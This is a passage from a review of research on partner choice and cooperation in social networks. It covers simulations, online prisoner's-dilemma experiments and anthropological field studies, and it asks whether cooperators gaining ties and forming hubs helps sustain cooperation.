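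The trade-off between prosperity and stability also appears when newcomers use other kinds of information. In *Cooperation dynamics in dynamical networks with history-based decisions* (Miles and Cavaliere, 2022), newcomers could see which players the last 10 to 50 newcomers had accepted or refused. The population was slightly less cooperative but more stable than when newcomers looked only at popularity, and its network was often more fragmented and poorer.

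Miles, Cavaliere and Yang (2024), in *Aiding the resilience of cooperation through the use of network rankings*, compared several ways of ranking potential contacts. For each setting, they let 1,000 networks of 100 players run for 10,000 steps and then turned one player into a defector. Payoffs were highest when newcomers favoured players with many contacts, or players whose contacts were well connected, but far fewer networks recovered from the defector. Favouring players who rarely lie on the shortest paths between others gave moderate payoffs and reduced recovery only slightly. Such players are less likely to connect separate groups, so favouring them may prevent defectors from reaching the whole population.

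One comparison in this study helps to separate the effect of the number of contacts from that of inequality. Some runs replaced the ranking with a random signal that favoured a link 80% of the time and gave no advantage to popular players. When newcomers also gave their own judgement a lot of weight, this produced many more contacts, higher payoffs and fewer recoveries. This suggests that additional links are dangerous even when newcomers do not seek out hubs. The separation is imperfect because newcomers still chose among their role model's contacts, where well-connected players appear more often.

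None of these models lets newcomers' caution evolve. Akçay expects caution to disappear once almost everyone cooperates, because being selective then brings little benefit. Players would accept anyone, and defectors could return. Akçay did not simulate this, but there is a hint of it in the study by Van Segbroeck and colleagues. When cooperators won easily, their eagerness to leave defectors hardly changed, so selection was doing little to maintain it. If Akçay is right, partner choice can protect cooperation permanently only if enough defectors keep appearing to make being selective worthwhile.

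## People who choose their partners, in experiments and in communities

In the earlier experiments on fixed networks, a player who wanted to stop helping a defector had to stop helping everyone. People who can leave a defector can keep cooperating with their other contacts. Experiments that allow this usually find more cooperation, sometimes much more. Few of them were designed to measure whether cooperators also gain more contacts, or whether the resulting inequality helps cooperation survive.

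### Changing some of the links each round

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, recruited people online and placed them in groups of about 20. Each pair of players had a 20% chance of being linked at the start, so players began with about four contacts. In every round a player either paid 50 points per contact to give each of them 100 (b/c = 2), or paid and gave nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

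Between rounds the researchers drew pairs of players at random. One member of each pair learned how the other had just behaved and could then cut the link between them, or create one if there was none, without the other's consent. In one condition the links never changed, in another the researchers drew 10% of all pairs per round, and in a third 30%. Cooperation declined in the first two and held steady in the third, where people tended to cut links with defectors and form them with cooperators.

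A cooperator can cut a link to a particular defector only if the researchers draw that pair and the cooperator is the one who decides. The chance of this is 15% per round when they draw 30% of pairs, and 5% when they draw 10%. Over four rounds of changes, the cooperator has a 48% chance of at least one opportunity in the faster condition and a 19% chance in the slower one. The result therefore looks like the threshold in the model of Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, below which cooperators escape too slowly.

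In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013), Jordan, Rand and colleagues used the same data to study how behaviour spread. They conclude that when links changed quickly, defection spread between contacts but cooperation did not, because defectors were fairly likely to try cooperating whatever their contacts did. They attribute this to a wish to attract new partners. Their account probably fits the early rounds best, since links changed most before about round 5. Across all rounds, defectors with a larger share of cooperating contacts switched to cooperation more often, even in the condition where links changed fastest.

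### Choosing whom to approach

In that experiment, the pairs who could change their link were chosen at random. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players choose which links to change. They ran 94 online games, each with 24 people and 12 rounds. Everyone began with five partners and could see what every other player had done in up to five previous rounds. Players could cut a link on their own but needed the other player's consent to form a new one.

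Wang and colleagues varied how often players could change partners, from one change in the whole game to 55, or to 253 in a few games. Without changes, cooperation fell steadily. When players could change partners after every round or every third round, it mostly stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end. Three changes per player over the whole game were enough for a significant effect, and further changes added less and less. They found no sign of a threshold and attribute the larger effect to free choice of partners and the need for consent.

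How people used these changes depended on the payoffs, so the researchers ran 12 of the games with harsher ones.

| | Original payoffs | Harsher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two cooperators | 4 | 4 |
| Defector against a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Cooperator against a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Each of two defectors | 1 | −1 |
| Changes that cut a link | 10% | 22% |

With the original payoffs, a cooperator who adds a cooperating partner gains 4 points per round, and one who cuts a defector saves only 1. Cooperators therefore used their changes to add partners, and they accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed. In games with three or five changes per round, nearly every possible link existed by round 4. Defecting then became very tempting, because a player with 23 cooperating partners gains 69 points per round by switching to defection, compared with 15 for a player with five.

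Late in the game, hardly any partners were left to add, so people no longer gave up anything by cutting a defector. Yet cooperators who met a few defectors at that stage mostly started to defect themselves. With the harsher payoffs, cutting a defector saves 5 points, which is more than a new cooperating partner brings. People cut more links, and in seven of the nine games with partner changes, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. On fixed scale-free networks, adding a constant to the payoffs changes who looks successful. When people can choose their partners, absolute payoffs matter for a different reason: they determine whether a link is worth having.

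Only 108 people filled the 2,256 places in these games, an average of about 21 games each. Wang and colleagues allowed for individual differences and experience in their statistics, but a small pool of regulars may have learned conventions that strangers would not share.

### When change is too fast

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) let each person take part only once. They placed 1,529 people in 90 networks averaging 17 players. Participants played the same game as in Rand, Arbesman and Christakis for 15 rounds, without being told how many rounds there would be. The researchers tested nine rates, drawing from 0% to 100% of all pairs per round, with ten networks at each rate. About 65% of people cooperated at first. Cooperation held up best at the 70% rate and declined more at both lower and higher rates.

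Shirado and colleagues explain this by how links between cooperators and defectors change. When changes are rare, people want contacts enough to accept defectors too. At rates of change between 70% and 90%, cooperators cut these links faster than defectors restore them. At 100%, defectors restore the links as fast as cooperators cut them, because a new link needs no consent, and some cooperators give up and defect.

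This account is incomplete. If cooperators always cut their links to defectors and defectors always restored them, half of all such pairs would end up linked at any rate above zero, because each side is equally likely to decide. A higher rate would only get them there sooner. The peak must therefore come from people choosing differently at different rates. Its exact position is also uncertain because there were only ten networks per rate, and the researchers put more weight on the shape of the curve.

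In the games of Wang, Suri and Watts, more frequent partner changes never reduced cooperation, probably because links required consent, so defectors could not reconnect at will to cooperators who had just left them. The learning agents of Weng and Lee, and those of Fan and colleagues, cooperated least at intermediate rates, where people in this experiment cooperated most. It seems unlikely that one speed of partner change is best for all the ways links can form.

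By round 15, cooperators tended to have more contacts than defectors and more central positions, whatever the rate. But losing contacts was a weak deterrent to defection. Players ended up with about ten contacts, and a player with ten contacts, seven of whom cooperate, earns 200 points by cooperating and 700 by defecting. Defecting becomes the worse choice only after it has driven away more than five of the seven cooperators. Many people probably cooperated for reasons other than their own earnings.

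Nishi, Shirado and Christakis (2015), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality*, tracked wealth in the same 90 networks, where everyone had started with 500 units. Wealth grew more, and was more equally distributed, at the intermediate rates of partner change.

### Who keeps their ties

Cooperators in these experiments may have had more contacts because they cooperated, or they may have cooperated because they had good contacts. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (Melamed, Simpson and Harrell, 2017) came closer to separating these explanations. About four weeks before the experiment, people answered a standard nine-item questionnaire that sorted most of them into prosocial people, who care about what others receive, and egoists, who mainly care about their own share. The researchers then divided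 the 360 participants into groups of 12 that were all prosocial, all egoistic or half and half.

Each group played 12 rounds on a fixed network and 12 on a changing one, in random order and with the original payoffs of Wang, Suri and Watts. Players could treat each contact differently. Everyone started with three contacts. On the changing network, a player could drop one contact after each round and received a random stranger instead, while the dropped player got no replacement. Players knew nothing about the strangers, so they could not rely on reputation.

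Players dropped 41% of contacts who defected and 15% of those who cooperated. By the end, prosocial players in the mixed groups had gained 0.48 contacts on average, and egoists had lost 0.36. Prosocial players' relationships lasted about one round longer than egoists', and the number of times a player had cooperated accounted for the difference. New contacts arrived at random, so prosocial players gained contacts because others dropped them less often. Cooperators gain contacts in the same way in the model of Eguíluz and colleagues.

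This is some of the best evidence for the first step of the loop. The researchers measured people's dispositions in advance and gave everyone the same number of ties, so the ties cannot have produced the dispositions. But the gain is modest, about half a tie on top of the three that players started with.

Melamed and colleagues also conclude that partner change raises cooperation only among prosocial people, but their figures support this less firmly. In the uniform groups, partner change multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 2.7 among prosocial players and by 1.9 among egoists. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two effects differ.

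Cooperation was highest in the groups where everyone was prosocial. Prosocial players cooperated less in the mixed groups, although they gained ties there while egoists lost them. If cooperation depended mainly on cooperators becoming better connected than defectors, one might expect prosocial players to cooperate more in the mixed groups. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of connections, because players in the mixed groups also had to deal with egoists.

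### Giving to those who have less

Poncela and colleagues assume that newcomers prefer high earners. Wardil and Hauert (2016), in *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks*, let people see each other's earnings and generosity and watched whom they chose. Groups of about 30 people played 60 rounds, starting with no links. Each one-way link cost the giver one token per round and brought the recipient two. Each player could add or remove up to two links per round.

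Dense networks formed quickly, and by the end players gave to between 62% and 69% of the others. Players who gave to many also tended to receive from many (rank correlation about 0.7), but Wardil and Hauert could not tell whether giving led to receiving or the reverse. About 60% of new links went to people who earned less than the giver. Of the links that players removed, 67% had gone to people who earned more than the giver in one version of the experiment, and 59% in another, where players could see who was giving to them.

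People therefore used their links to reduce differences, and no lasting division developed between rich and poor players or between generous and stingy ones. This contradicts the assumption of preferential attachment to high earners, at least for links of this kind. A one-way link is a gift that a rich recipient does not directly return, so players have little reason to seek out rich recipients. In the growing networks, by contrast, a newcomer who joins a cooperator earns something from the link.

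### Paying to find out, and moving away

Most of these experiments gave players free and accurate information about possible partners. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014) charged players for this information in *Know Thy Neighbor*. Players started with four contacts each and played 15 rounds. They could cut a link with a cooperator or a defector, or ask for a random new partner. Both players had to agree to a new link, and before agreeing, each could pay to learn what the other had just done. The low price was about half of what a player earned from mutual cooperation with one partner, and the high price was almost the full amount.

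| Price of information | Cooperation in the last round | Average number of contacts at the end | Cooperators who looked before accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | About 80% | About 6 | 95% |
| Low | 55% | About 5 | Just under 80% |
| High | 35% | Below 4 | About 60% |

When information was free, most networks ended with a dense group of cooperators and a few poorly connected defectors. At the high price, defectors prevailed every time and were fairly densely linked to each other. At the low price, both outcomes occurred. Cooperators had good reason to buy information, because a defecting partner loses them points in every round, but fewer of them bought it as the price rose. Defectors could then find partners who didn't know they were defectors. Having many contacts was therefore a sign of cooperation only where people could easily check on each other.

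People can also change partners by moving around in space, but this did not help cooperation in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015). Groups of 20 people played on a simulated grid of 8 × 8 squares, each with whoever occupied the eight squares around them. After each decision to cooperate or defect, a player could step into a neighbouring empty square. Cooperation started at about 40% and settled at about 20%, much as in earlier experiments on fixed grids. Small clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, when the players at their edges got tired of defectors.

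On a grid, a cooperator cannot leave one defector without also leaving the cooperators nearby. The new square may have unknown players next to it, and the defector can follow. The other experiments let people cut a single link and keep the rest, and those that required consent also let them refuse newcomers. Hubs could hardly form on the grid either, since nobody could have more than eight contacts. But the grid experiment differed from the others in all these ways at once, so we cannot tell whether the lack of hubs caused the failure.

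### Whether hubs did any of the work

The table gives the answers of the experiments to the three questions that the loop raises.

| Experiment | Did cooperators gain ties? | Did numbers of contacts become more unequal? | Did this raise cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, 2011 | Yes, when links changed quickly | Yes, when links changed quickly | No test |
| Wang and colleagues, 2012 | Nearly everyone did, and the article does not compare the two types | The article gives only averages | No test |
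| Shirado and colleagues, 2013 | Yes, by round 15 | Numbers were unequal, but the article does not compare rates | No test |
| Antonioni and colleagues, 2014 | Yes, when information was free | The final networks suggest it, but the article gives only averages | No test |
| Wardil and Hauert, 2016 | Generous people received from more people | No lasting divisions appeared | No test |
| Melamed and colleagues, 2017 | Prosocial people did | The article measures inequality in earnings only | No test |

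There is good evidence from people for the first step of the loop and some for the second. Nobody tested the third step by keeping numbers of contacts equal while still letting people choose their partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis found that the condition with more cooperation also had networks that were more unequal, but that condition gave people more opportunities to leave defectors, which could explain the cooperation by itself.

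The information players received in the experiments counts against a large role for hubs. In the models, a cooperating hub spreads cooperation because its contacts see that it earns a lot and copy it. But players did not learn what their contacts earned in the experiments of Rand, Arbesman and Christakis and of Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, and the screens apparently showed only a player's own earnings in those of Wang, Suri and Watts and of Shirado and colleagues. Players there cannot have become cooperative by copying high earners. A cooperating hub could still set an example for many people at once, but so could a defecting one.

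The other evidence comes from the networks of Wang, Suri and Watts, where cooperation remained high for several rounds when nearly every possible link existed. With every link in place, each of the 24 players has 23 contacts, so the variance in the number of contacts is zero. Cooperation had risen earlier, while links were still forming, so unequal numbers of contacts may have played some part at the beginning. They were not necessary for cooperation to continue, though with the original payoffs it did not last to the end.

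These groups were also small. No one in a group of 17 could have more than 16 contacts, while Santos and Pacheco's hubs could have more than a hundred. The experiments therefore cannot show what much larger hubs would do.

### Rich partners attract ties

Outside the laboratory, people also choose partners for their money, skills or connections. In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (2022), Melamed, Simpson and colleagues tested how wealth affects ties and cooperation. They recruited 1,080 people online and placed them in 40 networks, with an average of 27 players per network and about four ties per player. In each of 19 rounds, players chose a single amount, from 0 to 50 units, to give to each of their contacts. Every third round, they could drop one contact and propose a tie to someone new, who could accept or refuse. They saw each candidate's wealth and how much that person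 had given in the previous round.

The researchers independently varied players' starting wealth and the value of a gift. Players started either with 1,000 units each or with unequal amounts that averaged 1,000. The unequal amounts had a Gini coefficient of 0.3, about the level of Austria. This coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In half of the design, the recipient got two units for every unit given. In the other half, the value of each unit increased with the giver's wealth, so a rich cooperator was a better partner than a poor one, though a rich person who gave nothing was still no use as a partner.

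People looking for new partners preferred those who had given more and those who were richer. The preference for the rich was about twice as strong when wealth made gifts more valuable. Most people lost ties over time, but in this condition the rich lost fewer, and numbers of contacts became more unequal than in the networks where every gift doubled. Players with richer contacts also gave more when wealth increased the value of gifts, presumably to keep those contacts, whereas they gave less when every gift doubled.

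The researchers assigned starting wealth at random, so wealth clearly attracted the ties. Unequal starting wealth raised cooperation in the last four rounds. Making rich givers more valuable, the change that concentrated contacts, did not raise it significantly in those rounds. It raised cooperation earlier in the networks that started unequal, and later in those that started equal, once differences in wealth had appeared. Melamed and colleagues think cooperation was already so high at the end that it had little room to rise.

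Contacts can therefore pile up on a few people because of what they own, and a generous person with little wealth may lose out. About 15.5% of participants, or roughly 167 people, ended up with no ties. The risk was highest where players started unequal and wealth increased the value of gifts, even though people there cooperated more than elsewhere. At the end of the game, the Gini coefficient was 0.044 higher in networks that had started unequal. It was 0.016 higher where wealth increased the value of gifts, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

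Players in that experiment could always see each other's wealth. In a separate 2015 study, *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks*, Nishi, Shirado and colleagues tested the effect of this visibility. They had 1,462 people play in 80 networks that started with no, some or high inequality, and let players in only some networks see how rich their contacts were. Those who could see this cooperated less, had fewer ties and earned less in total. Visible wealth also made initial inequality more persistent, though initial inequality did comparatively little harm on its own.

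This fits poorly with the third step, because players in the models can copy high earners only if they see what others earn, and seeing this lowered cooperation among people. Grujić and Lenaerts had found the same on small lattices.

Partner choice seems to reduce earnings inequality in most settings. *The emergence of inequality in social groups* combines data from several experiments and finds that earnings are more unequal on fixed networks than on networks where people choose whom to keep, because people on fixed networks cannot escape those who exploit them. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell found the reverse in their mixed groups in 2017. Players there could defect against one contact and cooperate with another, so they already had some protection on a fixed network. That may explain the difference, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

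### Generous people in communities

Laboratory games last an hour or less, and strangers play them for small sums. Anthropologists have looked for the same pattern in communities where people depend on each other for food and labour. Lyle and Smith (2014) studied a village in the Andes where households contribute labour to shared projects. People who contributed more had better reputations, and people with better reputations had more people they could turn to for support. Bliege Bird and Power (2015) found that among Martu hunters in Western Australia, a hunter's place in the network of hunting partners was linked more to generosity in sharing meat than to success in hunting.

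Both findings are consistent with the first step of the loop, and the Martu result also separates generosity from productivity. Neither study tested whether ties became more concentrated over time, or whether this concentration made the community more cooperative.

In a 2012 study, Apicella and colleagues asked Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania whom they would like to camp with and to whom they would give honey. They also had them play a game in which they could keep sticks of honey or donate them to the camp. People who donated similar amounts were more likely to have ties with each other, and donations differed more between camps, and less within them, than expected by chance. The number of ties varied a lot from person to person, but the main result concerns who is linked to whom. It therefore fits the rival explanation from the models, in which cooperators succeed by meeting mostly other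 cooperators, at least as well as it fits the loop.

Harrison, Sciberras and James (2011), in *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network*, used a questionnaire to map the ties in a real social group, then asked its members to endure physical discomfort to earn money for themselves and for others. People endured more for those they were closer to. This finding concerns the strength of ties and does not show that people who endure more have more ties.

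All of these studies describe a community at roughly one time, so their results fit several explanations equally well. Generous people may attract ties. People with many ties may become more generous, because more neighbours notice what they do or because they have more help at home and so more time for shared work. Something else, such as family size, may cause both. Suppose large families in a village have 12 helpers and give eight days of work a year, while small families have six helpers and give four days. Each extra day of work then goes with 1.5 extra helpers. But if large families have more helpers because they have more relatives, a small family that worked four more days might gain none.

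Linked people may make similar donations for several reasons. They may choose partners who give as they do, they may copy the partners they have, or everyone in a camp may follow the same local custom. Only the first is partner choice, and neither the donations nor the GitHub data show which explanation is right.

*Egocentric Social Network Structure, Health, and Pro-Social Behaviors* (O'Malley, Arbesman and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the same national sample of Americans more than once. For each additional friend, people reported about 0.04 more kinds of helpful activity, so 25 more friends would go with one more activity. Following the same people makes it possible to rule out fixed differences between them, such as a lifelong sociable character. But the friends may come from the activity, as when somebody joins a volunteer group between two surveys and makes friends there.

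Communities also differ from the experiments in how people learn about each other. In the experiments, a computer screen correctly shows what a person did last. Outside the laboratory, according to Takács and colleagues, people depend heavily on gossip, which can contain mistakes or lies, and a listener may trust it more when it comes from several independent sources. Someone who is not especially generous can therefore gain ties through a reputation for generosity. Well-connected people also have more friends to speak well of them, so a good reputation may be partly a result of the ties it seems to explain.

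A field experiment could separate cause from effect. Researchers could choose some households at random, give them more time for communal work, for instance by paying for childcare, and count everyone's ties a year later. If the chosen households had gained more ties than the others, the likely cause would be the extra work or the attention it drew. To test the third step as well, the researchers would have to do this in only some villages and compare how much the households without this help contributed in each group of villages.
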